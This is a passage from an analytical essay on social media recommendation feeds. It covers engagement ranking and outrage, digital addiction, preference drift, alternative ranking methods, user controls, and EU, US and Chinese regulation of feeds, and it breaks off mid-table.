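Stanford's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* (2026) describes users as more likely to engage with content they disagree with. That is too broad, because most engagement was friendly, and only the rare, heavily weighted kind was often unfriendly.

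The researchers measured the mismatch directly but only inferred the loop behind it, because they didn't experimentally change the weights or people's replies. In an article published by Stuff, they say the mismatch was more than four times as large for Democrats as for Republicans, and attribute this to Democrats objecting more to the posts they reply to. But posts that were popular across X also tended to fit Republican values better, so Democrats might have seen more conflicting posts even if they had never replied to any.

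The data come from September and October 2024, and the ranking has changed since. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, agreed that predicted replies had been the largest cause of rage bait. He said X had made predicted replies count 15 times as much on friends' posts, and that this had cut rage bait by an order of magnitude. If he is right, the explanation looks much stronger, but this is the company's own account.

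A user may want to see some posts that conflict with her values. For example, she may reply to a politician she dislikes because she thinks somebody should, and may want to keep doing so.

### Habit and self-control

People will restrict their own social media use if they can, which is the clearest sign that they use it more than they want to. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) reports a 2020 experiment with roughly 2,000 American adults, covering six platforms. Participants used social media substantially less when they could set limits on their own future screen time. Those who were paid to use it less continued to do so after the payments ended, which suggests that using it is a habit. Participants also seemed to give little thought to how habits form, and to be only partly aware of their self-control problems.

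Allcott and colleagues put these results into an economic model. Brookings' *Digital addiction* reports their estimate that digital addiction drives about one-third of social media use. For someone who scrolls for 90 minutes a day, that would be 30 minutes. The estimate also implies that they would spend the other hour scrolling even with perfect self-control. It measures only time, and 30 unplanned minutes could be harmful at midnight even if they would be harmless on a train.

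A defender of revealed preference could reply that setting a limit is a choice too. If so, a user who sets a limit on Sunday and resents it on Monday has revealed two preferences, and her behaviour alone doesn't show which to respect. Allcott and colleagues favour the Sunday preference, as most people probably would.

### Users who would prefer that nobody used it

Even a user with perfect self-control may be worse off because a platform exists. Suppose a student values life at −10 if everyone, including her, uses Instagram, −50 if she is the only one not on it, and 0 if nobody uses it. She would need compensation worth 40 to quit alone, so the standard economic measure puts Instagram's benefit to her at 40. Yet she would give up 10 to make it disappear. Her daily use is rational, but it shows only that she prefers using Instagram to being left out.

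*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) estimates the welfare effects of TikTok and Instagram, using experiments that gave college students a financial incentive to answer honestly. By the standard measure, both platforms improved students' welfare. The estimates became negative when they included the harm to people who don't use a platform while others do.

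This result is harder to reconcile with revealed preference than evidence of poor self-control is, because nobody in the example makes a mistake. It may not hold for older adults, whose social lives probably depend less on these apps. It also concerns whether the platforms should exist rather than how they rank posts, since a chronological Instagram could trap students just as well if all their friends were on it. Engagement ranking would make the trap worse if it led those friends to spend more of their social lives there.

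### Whose verdict counts

In the cases so far, people's wants have conflicted but not changed. Now suppose a listener plays only pop in January. Her music service keeps adding jazz, and by December she loves it. A viewer starts the same year watching news reports. His feed leads him to furious commentary, and by December he prefers it. Suppose both would give the same ratings out of ten.

| | Rating by January tastes | Rating by December tastes |
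|---|---|---|
| Original feed (pop or news) | 6 | 4 |
| New feed (jazz or outrage) | 3 | 8 |

Both have lost 3 points by their January tastes and gained 4 by their December tastes. Many people would call her shift to jazz an improvement and his shift to outrage a loss, but the ratings are identical, so no rule that uses only ratings can treat the two differently. Averaging over the year doesn't help. Nor does requiring each person's January and December selves to approve, since that would rule out the jazz as well as the outrage.

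One view is that the earlier self should decide:

- A recommender shouldn't get credit for satisfying tastes that it created.
- The January tastes came before this change, so the recommender didn't create them by making it.
- Therefore the January tastes should judge the feed.

Judging by the January tastes protects the viewer, but it counts the listener's discovery of jazz as a harm. It would do the same to almost any education, since people often can't appreciate a thing until they have learned about it. Earlier recommendations may also have helped form the January tastes. Someone who has used feeds since she was 13 may have no adult tastes that formed without them.

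The later self has a claim too:

- What matters is how life goes for the person living it.
- In December, that person has December tastes, and she has tried both feeds.
- Therefore the December tastes should judge the feed.

On this view, both changes were good. But as Carroll, Foote and colleagues pointed out, any change would then count as good if the recommender made it thorough enough. Having tried both feeds also qualifies the viewer to compare them less than it might seem, because he now judges calm news with a taste for anger and may not remember what he liked about it.

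The remaining candidate is the self that a person would endorse:

- People have meta-preferences about what to like and how their likes should change.
- Meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary tastes. In an example from Ashton and Franklin, a nearby fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants to eat now, but not her wish to be healthy.
- Respecting a person's autonomy means judging a change by whether she endorses it.

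This can separate the two cases. The listener may always have wished she understood jazz, while the viewer may enjoy outrage but be ashamed of it. Ashton and Franklin would call his taste a "guilty pleasure" and hers a "righteous" one. They add that preventing a change can also be wrong, because it may leave someone with tastes she wants to change.

The main objection is that endorsement can change along with taste. The viewer may feel guilty about watching furious commentary at first, but decide after a year of it that anger is a citizen's duty. One could ask whether he endorses this new attitude, but Ashton and Franklin allow any number of levels of meta-preference, so the same question could be asked at every level. Many people will also have no meta-preference about a particular taste. If the listener had never thought about jazz, her January meta-preferences would not cover it.

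It might help to look at how the preference changed. The viewer might accept that good reporting could change his mind, but object if he learned that his feed had picked out the other side's worst posts. But a change can also be acceptable when no argument was involved. The listener probably came to like jazz through repetition, as people do with many things, and few would mind.

The endorsed self still seems the best of the three standards, because it uses information about people that the other two leave out. A platform could ask users about their meta-preferences before and after a change, and again after a few weeks away from the new material. If the viewer's approval of outrage disappeared after a month of ordinary news, there would be reason to discount it. The test is imperfect, since a real love of jazz might also fade after a month without any. The technical penalties on preference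 shifts don't avoid this problem, because someone still has to choose the "safe" baseline.

### The charge of paternalism

If a platform stops giving people what they click on and instead gives them what their better selves would want, someone has to decide what that is. Whoever decides may simply be writing down their own tastes. Examples in this area suspiciously often treat jazz as an improvement and celebrity gossip as a vice. A platform could also promote whatever suits it and claim that users would endorse its choices.

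A common reply is that no ranking is neutral, so keeping the current one is also a choice. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) argues that engagement-ranked feeds may favour particular individualistic values without anyone having chosen them. In the data from X, the algorithm promoted posts about tradition, rules and security, and demoted posts about caring for others and protecting nature. A chronological feed isn't neutral either, because it gives someone who posts twenty times a day twenty times as much space as someone who posts once.

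The reply is correct, but it shows only that platforms can't avoid influencing people, not that every kind of influence is equally acceptable. A host who moves the chips because a guest asked her to is respecting the guest's wishes, while one who moves them because she disapproves of chips is overriding them. The limits in Allcott and colleagues' experiment resemble the first case, because people set them for themselves. A platform that asks users what they want more of, acts on the answers and lets them change their minds is less paternalistic than one that decides for them, and arguably less so than one that treats every angry reply as a request for more of the same.

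That defence works only for effects on the users themselves. Someone may have asked for a feed of attacks on the other party. Epstein told 404 Media that feeds built on people's values could turn into echo chambers, which he called "very scary".

### Creators and people who never log in

How much creators post is no better a guide to their welfare than watch time is to viewers' welfare. Someone may post daily because she loves her audience or because she is afraid of losing it. The experiments on Twitter and Reddit found that attention led people to post more, but didn't measure whether they were glad to.

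Competition can trap creators in the same way as the students. Suppose ten creators share 10,000 views a week in proportion to how many videos each makes. If each makes two videos, each gets 1,000 views. If one makes four, she gets about 1,800. Once everyone makes four, each is back to 1,000 views for twice the work. Anyone who returned to two would drop to about 530, so nobody wants to be the first to slow down. Viewers may benefit from the wider choice, and a full account would have to weigh that gain against the creators' extra work.

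Creators' preferences can also change. Brady and colleagues' experiments suggest that people can learn from likes to express more outrage. If a calm commentator becomes a furious one, judging her welfare raises the same problem as judging the viewer's, because she might now be proud of a change that would have appalled her earlier self.

What a platform rewards can affect people who never use it. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that people who post learn from ranking which content spreads, and that this gradually changes the information available to everyone. If a party turns to negative campaigning because it does well on Facebook, voters without an account may hear the same attacks in speeches and on television. Nobody has a good estimate of the size of this effect, and newsrooms responded only slightly to Facebook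 metrics on average. But surveys of users will miss any effect on non-users, however carefully researchers word them. Even if all the viewers of an angry feed endorsed their own anger, the feed could still be bad for the neighbours they had learned to despise.

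## What platforms can change in ranking and user control

Platforms could rank posts partly by whether people are glad they saw them, as well as by likes and replies. Creators would adapt to this measure too, so it has to be hard to exploit.

### Asking people what was worth their time

The simplest method is a survey. The platform asks a small sample of users whether a post was worth their time, trains a model on the answers, and uses it to predict how everyone else would answer for each candidate post. In the earlier example, the parking rant scored 0.35 and the recipe video scored 0.30 when comments had a weight of 4. Suppose the model predicts a 70% chance that the user would call the recipe video worth her time, and a 30% chance for the rant. If the platform adds this prediction to the score with any weight above 0.125, the recipe video ranks first.

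Surveys interrupt people, and those who answer may not be typical. Ratings are also biased. YouTube users, for example, rate familiar videos higher. Creators would find survey answers harder to game than replies because they never see the answers, though they can still get good ratings by flattering their audience. The feed that researchers built from Twitter users' highest-rated tweets was calmer, but nobody used it day to day, so the study can't show how much less time people would have spent on Twitter.

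To get a less impulsive answer, the platform could ask people the next day whether they regretted an evening's scrolling, and try to predict regret. This might separate the two causes of long sessions in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, good videos and merely gripping ones. Someone who regrets watching 200 videos can't say which ones caused the regret, so the platform would have to find and demote videos that turn up unusually often in regretted sessions, and then accept shorter sessions. Creators could escape the penalty by making videos that viewers remember fondly even when they regret the evening. The model gives a reason to try this approach, but it isn't evidence that the approach works on a live feed.

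### Rewarding people's return

Platforms care about retention, but it is slow to measure. Netflix therefore trains its recommender on plays and thumbs-up ratings as proxies, according to *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026). Pinterest's revisit model, described in *Save, Revisit, Retain*, predicts whether a user will come back to a post she saved, a measure between those immediate reactions and long-term retention. In a two-month live test with about 12 million users in each group, clicks on revisited posts rose more when the researchers counted returns within seven days than when they counted only same-day returns.

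Saves and return visits seem a better target for ranking than the next click, since few people save a post and come back to it by accident. They are still forms of engagement, though. People also return to apps out of habit or because their friends are there, so high retention doesn't prove that they are glad to be back. Creators can also game return visits by ending every video on a cliffhanger and promising the answer the next day.

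### Favouring posts that both sides approve of

Suppose a platform has 70 left-wing users and 30 right-wing ones. A post attacking the right pleases 90% of the left and 10% of the right, while a post explaining a new tax pleases 55% and 50%. The attack ranks higher by total approval, with 66 people to about 54. If the platform instead scores each post by its approval in whichever group likes it less, the explanation ranks higher, with 50% to 10%.

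X uses a subtler version of this idea for Community Notes, the corrections that users write for one another's posts. Its basic formula is

predicted rating = average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The software estimates all of these numbers from the ratings, so raters don't have to declare a party. If only like-minded people approve of a note, the last term accounts for their approval and the note's helpfulness stays low.

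A platform that ranked its feed this way would lose some of the replies that attacks provoke. The ranking would work slowly, because a post needs ratings from both camps, and it would penalise true claims that one side dislikes. Creators could respond with inoffensive posts such as kitten videos, and organised groups could imitate their opponents' ratings for a while before approving their own side's posts. Community Notes uses this kind of ranking on a live platform, but only to choose corrections, which is a narrower task than filling a feed. The closest feed experiment, Piccardi and colleagues' test on X, demoted hostility rather than promoting agreement, so it offers only indirect support.

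### Why short tests miss adaptation

Companies often test a new ranking on a small share of users for a week or two. That may be too short for users to adapt, as Facebook found with its extra notifications.

Creators will hardly notice a new ranking that is tested on a small share of users. Suppose the ranking would double the reach of calm posts, and 1% of users try it. A calm creator who normally gets 100,000 views now gets 101,000, which gives her no reason to change her work. The test therefore measures how viewers respond to the content that the old ranking encouraged.

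A similar problem occurs if data from both groups trains the same recommender, because 99% of the new data still comes from people using the old ranking. Training a separate model for the test group fixes this but leaves that model with only 1% of the data.

If the platform had stopped measuring when the sleep reminder campaign ended, it would have missed two months of changed feeds. Luo and colleagues conclude that platforms should treat any campaign aimed at users as training data for the recommender too, and judge it by its long-term effects on the whole system.

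One remedy is a holdback, in which some users keep the old version for months while everyone else gets the new one. Netflix periodically runs such tests on a small fraction of its members. Engineers have to maintain both versions, and if the changes are good, the held-out members get a worse service. The comparison also covers many changes at once, so it may not show which ones mattered. Creators can't easily game a holdback because they don't know which viewers are in it. But it can't capture most of their adaptation, since the held-out viewers choose from content that creators made for everyone else.

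Researchers can also study viewers and creators separately. Hu, Huang and Zhang ran one experiment on a short-video platform that removed half of small creators' videos from the candidate pool to see how viewers responded, and another on how reach affects creators.

When a platform tests a change aimed at one side of its market, it should also check whether the change harms the other side. *Not All Matches Are Equally Valuable* (2026) describes a four-week live experiment on Wantedly Visit, a job-matching platform, with about 3,000 recruiters in each group. The experiment compared recommendations designed to keep users on the platform with ones that maximised matches, and tracked whether companies left. The two test groups could affect each other because they shared a platform. A video platform could similarly track how many creators quit when it tests ways to retain viewers.

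### Trials of more varied feeds

Editors at NU.nl, a free Dutch news site, worried that personalisation would narrow what people read. *Enhancing Diversity in News Recommendations Increases Click-Through Rates* (Verachtert, Falk and Bauer, 2026) reports a two-week live test of three ways to prevent this.

The crudest method takes the best-matching article from each topic in turn. If a reader's top matches are ten sports articles, three on politics, two more on sports and one on the economy, her six recommendations will be sports, politics, economy, sports, politics, sports. NU.nl has only six main topics, so this method often recommended subjects that readers had no interest in, and it could still recommend two nearly identical sports articles.

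The other two methods compare the articles' text. They start with the reader's best matches and repeatedly delete the article with the highest total similarity to the others. Suppose two reports of the same football match have a similarity of 0.9, and an election story has a similarity of 0.1 to the first and 0.2 to the second. The totals are 1.0 and 1.1 for the match reports and 0.3 for the election story, so the software deletes the second match report. It does this even if that report was the reader's favourite, because it uses how well articles suit her only to pick the initial candidates.

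The version that used a language model to compare articles made the lists more varied and increased the share of recommendations that people clicked on. Readers in a follow-up study also found its recommendations more relevant. This may be because NU.nl's recommender matches articles to what a person has already read, so it tends to pick several reports of the same event. Removing the repeats leaves space for other articles.

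The trial is good evidence that a news site can reduce repetition without losing clicks, but it doesn't show that readers became interested in new subjects. NU.nl also chooses what it publishes. On an open platform, creators could reword copied posts to make them look different, or file them under a topic with little competition.

In six countries, Pinterest balanced the range of skin tones in its suggestions. *Designing Inclusive Platforms* (2025) reports that engagement with previously under-represented content rose by 15%, while overall activity on the platform did not change. The paper presents this as users embracing diversity, but if the redesign had raised that content's exposure by 15%, people would have engaged with it 15% more without liking it any better. The more secure finding is that the change did little or no harm to overall activity.

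Neither trial tests the long-run prediction of Lin and colleagues' model that broad exposure eventually makes creators alike, while top-k truncation keeps them different. To test it, researchers would need to run a much longer trial and measure what creators produced.

### Buttons, resets and requests in plain language

Following an account used to be the main way to control a feed. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, wrote in a June 2026 post that this tool "quietly stopped working" as recommended posts from strangers took over (reproduced in Civic Tech Guide's *Your Algorithm*).

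Other controls can be weak too. Suppose X predicts a 10% chance that a user will like a post and a 1% chance that they will reply. Under the August 2026 weights, these add 0.10 to the post's score. A 0.1% chance of "not interested", weighted at −43.2, subtracts 0.04. If the user presses that button on a similar post and the predicted chance rises to 0.3%, it subtracts 0.13, making the score negative. But one press may barely change the prediction, leaving the score almost the same. The Mozilla Foundation tested YouTube's controls with over 20,000 volunteers in 2022 and estimated that "Not interested" prevented only about 11% of unwanted recommendations, compared with 43% for "Don't recommend channel".

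A feed reset goes further by discarding the platform's record of a user's interests. This could undo an accidental imbalance like the one between cookery and travel videos. However, if the feed has already changed her tastes, her new clicks will soon lead it back to the same content. The platform's predictions will also be worse while it relearns what she likes, and creators who are good at attracting newcomers' attention may benefit most.

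The newest controls let people describe what they want to see. Mosseri explains that ranking models represent content as numbers nobody can interpret, and that language models can now describe groups of similar posts in ordinary words. Ammon News' *Social media's next evolution* (2026) surveys several of these tools, and Hutchinson's *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* (2026) describes Facebook's.

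| Control | Launch | What a user can do |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok, Manage Topics | 2024 | Move sliders for broad topics such as sports or dance; since 2025, filter out keywords and their synonyms |
| Instagram, Your Algorithm | December 2025 for Reels, June 2026 for the main feed | See the topics Instagram has inferred, and add or remove some |
| Threads, Dear Algo | February 2026 | Publish a request that changes her feed for three days |
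| Threads, Your Algo | June 2026 | Make a private request lasting one, three or seven days |
| Facebook, Your Algorithm | Chat prompt added October 2026 | Type what she wants, and answer questions after pressing "Interested" or "Not interested" |

*Threads' new 'Dear Algo' feature* (Peters, 2026) reports that Threads users were already addressing posts to "Dear Algo" before Meta built the feature. Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026) gives the example of asking for more posts about podcasts, and says that users can repost someone else's request to apply it to their own feed. Neither this announcement nor the one for Your Algo gives figures on how many people use the tools or how much their feeds change. According to PPC Land's *Meta lets Threads users boss the algorithm around for three days*, Meta didn't disclose how much weight a request carries relative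 to other signals.

Showing people their inferred preferences is close to what Ashton and Franklin proposed, and it lets users act on their meta-preferences. Someone who enjoys celebrity gossip but wishes she didn't can remove it from the list. The time limits on Threads suit a passing mood better, because anyone who always wants less stressful news would have to ask at least 52 times a year. But a temporary request might have a lasting effect that the user didn't ask for. Three days of podcast posts give the recommender data on how the user responds to them, and the sleep reminders suggest that a feed can stay changed after a boost ends.

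These tools may do platforms' business very little harm. Mosseri thinks giving users more control is good for the business, and a feed that matches people's requests may well increase engagement. Platforms may be less keen on controls that would reduce recommendations. Bell (2026) points out in *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now* that when Instagram's tool launched on the main feed in June, users couldn't ask it for more posts from accounts they followed, although Mosseri said Instagram was working on requests for particular people. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Instagram implements algorithm opt-out for US teens* that Instagram began letting American teenagers opt out of its algorithm in December, but it did so as part of a legal settlement.

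Creators could exploit users' requests by adding phrases from popular ones to unrelated posts. Dear Algo makes this easier because its requests are public. PPC Land suggests that posts matching a popular request might briefly reach more people.

### Clicking to train the feed

People who can't tell a feed what they want can still try to train it through their behavior. A user might press "like" on every pottery video she sees, including dull ones, and scroll quickly past gossip she would have enjoyed. The recommender then learns something closer to the preferences she wishes she had, but its data becomes a less accurate record of what she enjoys.

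Avoiding recommendations has a price for users too. In the model by Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, a user's welfare is

λ × average enjoyment − (1 − λ) × change in her opinion

where λ is how much she cares about enjoyment. Suppose clicking freely gives her an enjoyment of 0.8 and moves her opinion by 0.3, while clicking less gives her 0.4 and moves it by 0.1. Clicking less is better for her only if λ is below one third. The platform loses either way, because its payoff in the model is the click rate. The evidence comes from proofs and simulations, with no data on real users' opinions.

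Some users also deliberately engage with content, or avoid it, to influence what other people see. In a survey for *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026), 32 of 100 users of recommendation platforms said they had done this. Book fans on TikTok, for example, have organised to boost marginalised authors they think the algorithm suppresses. Fedorova and colleagues use game theory to work out when such campaigns succeed.

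In the model, the recommender finds broad patterns in a table of users' ratings and discards those that are too weak. In an invented example, four readers rate a popular book 1 and a niche book 0, and two others do the reverse. The strength of each pattern, called its singular value, is here the square root of the number of readers who prefer that book, so it is 2 for the popular book and 1.41 for the niche one. If the recommender discards anything below 1.5, it loses the two readers' preference for the niche book and recommends the popular one to everybody.

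Suppose one fan of the popular book helps the niche readers by also giving the niche book a rating of η. If η is above about 0.76, the weaker pattern passes 1.5 and the two niche readers get the book they want. If η is above 1, the helper will start getting the niche book too, although she prefers the popular one. A second helper giving the same rating would undo the benefit, because the recommender would treat the two books as a single taste. Helpers therefore need to coordinate, and Fedorova and colleagues' method for choosing η requires participants to share information.

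A successful campaign can provably also benefit the platform it is protesting against, because recommendations become more accurate and the extra clicks count as engagement. The platform may therefore have little reason to fix the problem itself. Advertisers might be less pleased if many of those clicks came from people with no interest in what they clicked on.

Fedorova and colleagues also tested the idea by simulating a campaign with real reading histories from the book site Goodreads. They trained a language model to recommend young-adult books, then retrained it as if 80% of the readers who mainly liked the 30 most popular books had boosted ten niche ones. Recommendations for the targeted niche readers improved significantly, and overall accuracy hardly changed. However, few real campaigns could recruit such a large share of mainstream readers. A publisher with enough fake accounts could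 also use the same method to promote a book that few readers want.

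## What the law requires of recommendation feeds

The main European law on recommendation feeds is the Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied in full since February 2024. Its strictest duties apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including TikTok, YouTube, Instagram, Facebook and X. Two EU proposals also address design that keeps people scrolling. American states have focused on minors, and China has had rules on recommendation systems since 2022.

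### Disclosure and the feed without profiling

Article 27 of the DSA requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommenders and why some matter more than others. Users learn only a little from this about how the platform turns predictions into exposure. In the earlier example, the recipe video ranked above the parking rant when a comment had a weight of 2 and below it when the weight was 4, but "comments count for more than likes" would accurately describe both rankings.

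Article 38 requires the largest platforms to offer a version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling, meaning automated analysis of personal data to predict things such as a person's interests. In that version, a user's inferred preferences no longer affect what she sees, but the feed doesn't have to be chronological. TikTok's version shows videos that are popular locally and around the world. The selection still depends on other people's engagement, so popular videos keep gaining exposure. Spotify's podcast experiment suggests that a list of popular items concentrates attention more than personal recommendations do.

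The option is also of little use if the platform hides it or keeps switching it off. In October 2025 the Amsterdam District Court ruled against Meta in a case brought by the digital rights group Bits of Freedom. It ordered Meta to make the option easy to reach on Facebook and Instagram, and to remember a user's choice when they reopened the app. Even a lasting opt-out may not undo the feed's earlier effects, since switching X's algorithm off did not reverse the shift in opinions that switching it on had caused.

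### Risk assessments, audits and data access

Articles 34 and 35 could do more to address slow changes. The largest platforms must assess the "systemic risks" of their services at least once a year, including risks from their recommenders, and must take reasonable steps to reduce them. These risks include harm to mental well-being, elections and media pluralism. An independent auditor checks compliance every year, and the Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

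Preference drift isn't on the list, but it could be covered if it damaged people's mental health or public debate. The item on media pluralism could cover effects on creators, for instance if a ranking rewarded partisan stories so heavily that news outlets stopped producing other kinds. However, the platform writes its own assessment, and the law doesn't require it to measure users' tastes or the variety of creators' work.

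Article 40 lets approved researchers request data that platforms don't publish, if they need it to study these risks. Under detailed rules that took effect in October 2025, they can request data such as records of what individual users saw and how they engaged with it, and the results of A/B tests. Researchers could use these records to check how strongly a recommender responds to clicks, and whether creators change their work after gaining reach. The records wouldn't reveal what a user liked before she saw her feed, and the article doesn't clearly let researchers make a platform run a new experiment.

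Researchers have also had difficulty getting simpler data. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to data that was already public.

### The cases on addictive design

In February 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's design broke the DSA. It objected to infinite scroll, autoplay, persistent notifications and the highly personalised recommender (DSA Observatory, *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under DSA*, 2026). The finding was based on Article 34, because the Commission thought TikTok had not properly assessed and reduced the risks of these features (Verfassungsblog, 2026).

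On 10 July, the European Commission made a similar preliminary finding against Meta (*Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach*, 2026). It suggested that Meta turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, introduce effective screen-time breaks and make its recommender "less engagement-oriented". Meta can reply before any final decision. It responded by pointing to a tool that can cap daily use at 15 minutes (Country News, 2026). *Press-Release Governance* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) calls the legal basis of the finding contestable.

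Removing autoplay and adding breaks would mainly affect how much people watch. Changing what the recommender rewards could also change what creators make, but a requirement to be "less engagement-oriented" is too vague to guarantee that change. Meta could lower the weight on comments by a tenth and say it had complied. A regulator could instead require a minimum weight for users' answers about whether a post was worth their time, and check the ranking code.

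A separate inquiry into "rabbit holes" on Facebook and Instagram is the most relevant to preference drift. PPC Land reports that the inquiry concerns how Meta's recommenders may exploit minors' vulnerabilities and inexperience, and that it remained open after the July finding. Tests with automated accounts could show whether the recommender responds to a teenager's clicks with more extreme material, but not whether that material changes what the teenager wants.

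### Two European proposals

The European Commission proposed the KIDS Act on 17 September 2026. *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?* (Galissaire, 2026) explains that the act would turn parts of the Commission's existing guidelines on minors into binding rules. Article 9 would prohibit social media and video platforms from using designs intended or likely to encourage compulsive or excessive use by minors, and other provisions cover recommenders. The protections would apply to all users except those whom an age check had shown to be over 18.

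Under the European Commission's planned rules, children under 13 generally couldn't have their own accounts, and those aged 13 and 14 could have only a "mini account" supervised by a parent. Smalley (2026), in *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law*, reports that these accounts would be limited to an hour a day. The age limits would delay younger children's entry into the feedback loop but wouldn't change how it works for anyone else.

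The Digital Fairness Act, proposed on 11 November, would also protect adults. Existing law on unfair commercial practices predates the attention economy (European Commission, *Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). Neither proposal is law. Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions on the Digital Fairness Act, which would apply 12 months after entering into force (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). The two proposals are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions, according to *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026).

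Under the Digital Fairness Act, users could switch off features that a company designed to encourage compulsive use, or could reasonably foresee would encourage it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Digital Fairness Act*). *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) gives autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling and engagement streaks as examples from Article 17. Personalised recommenders aren't among these examples, although the general description might cover them. Early on, the Commission considered letting users opt out of algorithmic recommendations, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

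The proposal also clarifies that continuing to use a service counts as a "transactional decision" (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*). This matters for free feeds, where users spend time instead of money. But a rule about distorted decisions is poorly suited to preference drift. The viewer in the earlier example, who moved from news to outrage, might make every choice freely, according to his tastes at the time. The problem, if there is one, is how those tastes changed over the year.

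### American laws and free speech

New York and California each passed a law in 2024 that restricts "addictive feeds" for minors. Broadly, platforms may not use information about minors or their devices to select or rank posts for them unless a parent consents. Minors can still search and see posts from accounts they follow. Like Article 38 of the DSA, these laws limit the use of inferred preferences to decide what users see, but they do so by default. They don't require a chronological feed, so a platform could apparently show every teenager the same list of popular videos.

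New York's restrictions take effect 180 days after the state's attorney general issues final rules, which she proposed in draft in September 2025. Until January 2027, California's restriction covers only users whom a platform actually knows to be minors. From then on, the law requires platforms to determine users' ages.

NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Meta and Google, challenged California's law under the First Amendment. It argues that arranging posts is an editorial choice, like a newspaper's decision about what to put on its front page, and that minors have a right to receive lawful speech. California replies that its law restricts a method of ranking and leaves every post available.

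In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that a platform expresses itself when it curates posts according to its own content standards. It left open whether the same is true of a feed that responds only to how users behave. Real rankings mix the two. X's formula predicts what each user will do, but its large penalty for reports and its reduced score for repeated posts by one author also reflect views about what makes a good feed.

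In September 2025 the Ninth Circuit refused to block California's feed restrictions, but it blocked a rule requiring platforms to hide like counts from minors by default. The court held that whether a feed is expressive depends on the platform, so NetChoice couldn't litigate the question for all its members at once. Google, Meta and TikTok filed their own suits that November.

### China's rules on recommendation

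China's Provisions on the Administration of Algorithmic Recommendation, which took effect in March 2022, require platforms to let users turn off personalised recommendations and delete the tags that describe their interests. Platforms must not design algorithms that lead users into addiction. Services able to influence public opinion must register their algorithms with the government.

Deleting tags changes the preferences a platform has inferred about a user, while the off switch changes what the user is shown. In a campaign that began in November 2024, China went further and told platforms to prevent "information cocoons", its usual term for filter bubbles, and to stop pushing very similar content to keep users hooked. This makes the diversity of what each user sees a legal concern in its own right. An inspector could measure it from exposure records, for example by calculating the entropy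 of what each user saw every month, but a varied feed would not prove that the user's tastes had stayed broad.

The same provisions require platforms to promote "mainstream values", which shapes the rewards creators receive much more directly than any European or American rule does. They also show the risk of giving a government power over drift in people's opinions, because officials who can order a platform to stop changing opinions in a bad direction must first decide which directions are bad.

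### Opt-out or default

Australia's government is planning to limit algorithmic feeds for users generally. *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes a system with a chronological feed by default and an algorithmic feed that users could opt in to. Other coverage calls it an opt-out. The two could have very different effects because many people never change a default. For example, most participants in the X experiment had been using the default feed, although some would surely have chosen it anyway.

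The choice of default matters even more for creators. Suppose a newcomer gets 1,000 views a week, all from the recommended feeds of people who don't follow her. If 5% of users opt out, she still gets about 950 and has little reason to change what she makes. If the default becomes chronological and 80% of users keep it, she gets about 200. A creator who depends on provoking strangers would lose just as much. So an opt-out that few people use mainly affects those people, while a new default could change what everyone else finds on the platform.

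The best argument for a chronological default is that it would weaken the reward for rage bait, but it would also make it harder for unknown creators to find an audience, which is a serious drawback. On Facebook in 2020, the chronological feed also contained more material from untrustworthy sources than the algorithmic feed. Platforms add that people use chronological feeds less even when they say they prefer them. Hutchinson replies that less scrolling might be good for society, which is reasonable but depends on what people would do instead.

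A similar dispute surrounds the Digital Fairness Act. Domínguez de Olazábal, who works for the campaign group European Digital Rights (EDRi), reports that the Commission considered disabling attention-maximising features by default for everyone but rejected the idea, partly because it would disrupt business models and consumers' experience. She fears a repeat of cookie banners, with companies making the controls so annoying that people blame the law. In the Commission's consultation, 58% of respondents who supported EU action on addictive design wanted such features to be opt-in. That figure excludes respondents who opposed action, so it doesn't measure what most Europeans want.

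A third possibility is to set no default and make each new user choose a feed, with a yearly reminder. This would avoid relying on inertia, but it would need strict rules for how the choice screen is worded.

### Who needs protecting, and from what

Restrictions for minors have wider support. The consumer group BEUC (2025) wants engagement-based recommenders turned off by default for minors, and a European Parliament committee suggested banning them for minors, according to Lewis Silkin (2025). The argument is that children have less self-control and less settled tastes. But the best evidence that a feed changes opinions comes from adults on X, and none of the large feed experiments measured preference drift in children. A rule for minors also forces platforms to check adults' ages, which somewhat reduces their privacy.

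Critics doubt that addictive design is a valid category. The think tank ITIF (2026) argues that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder and that the Commission confuses it with ordinary engagement. On this view, the Commission's standard would also make a gripping novel suspect. The point about diagnosis is fair, but people can overuse something without being ill. Allcott and colleagues found that people used social media less when they could set their own limits. A feed also differs from a novel because it can adjust what comes next to each user's behaviour.

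According to *TikTok and the Digital Fairness Act*, TikTok wants the EU to enforce existing laws before adding new ones, and defends personalisation as good for consumers and small businesses.

Lawmakers also have to choose between regulating designs and regulating outcomes. An inspector can check in minutes whether autoplay is off, but a company may replace it with another feature that has the same effect. A duty to reduce harm also covers future designs, but someone has to measure the harm, and platforms could remove lawful posts to be safe. The DSA mostly takes a middle course by requiring platforms to assess and reduce risks without setting a measurable target. The table compares the scope of each instrument.

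| Instrument | Status | Link it mainly reaches | Could it reach slow change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act | In force | Ranking and exposure | Yes, through risk assessments and data access |
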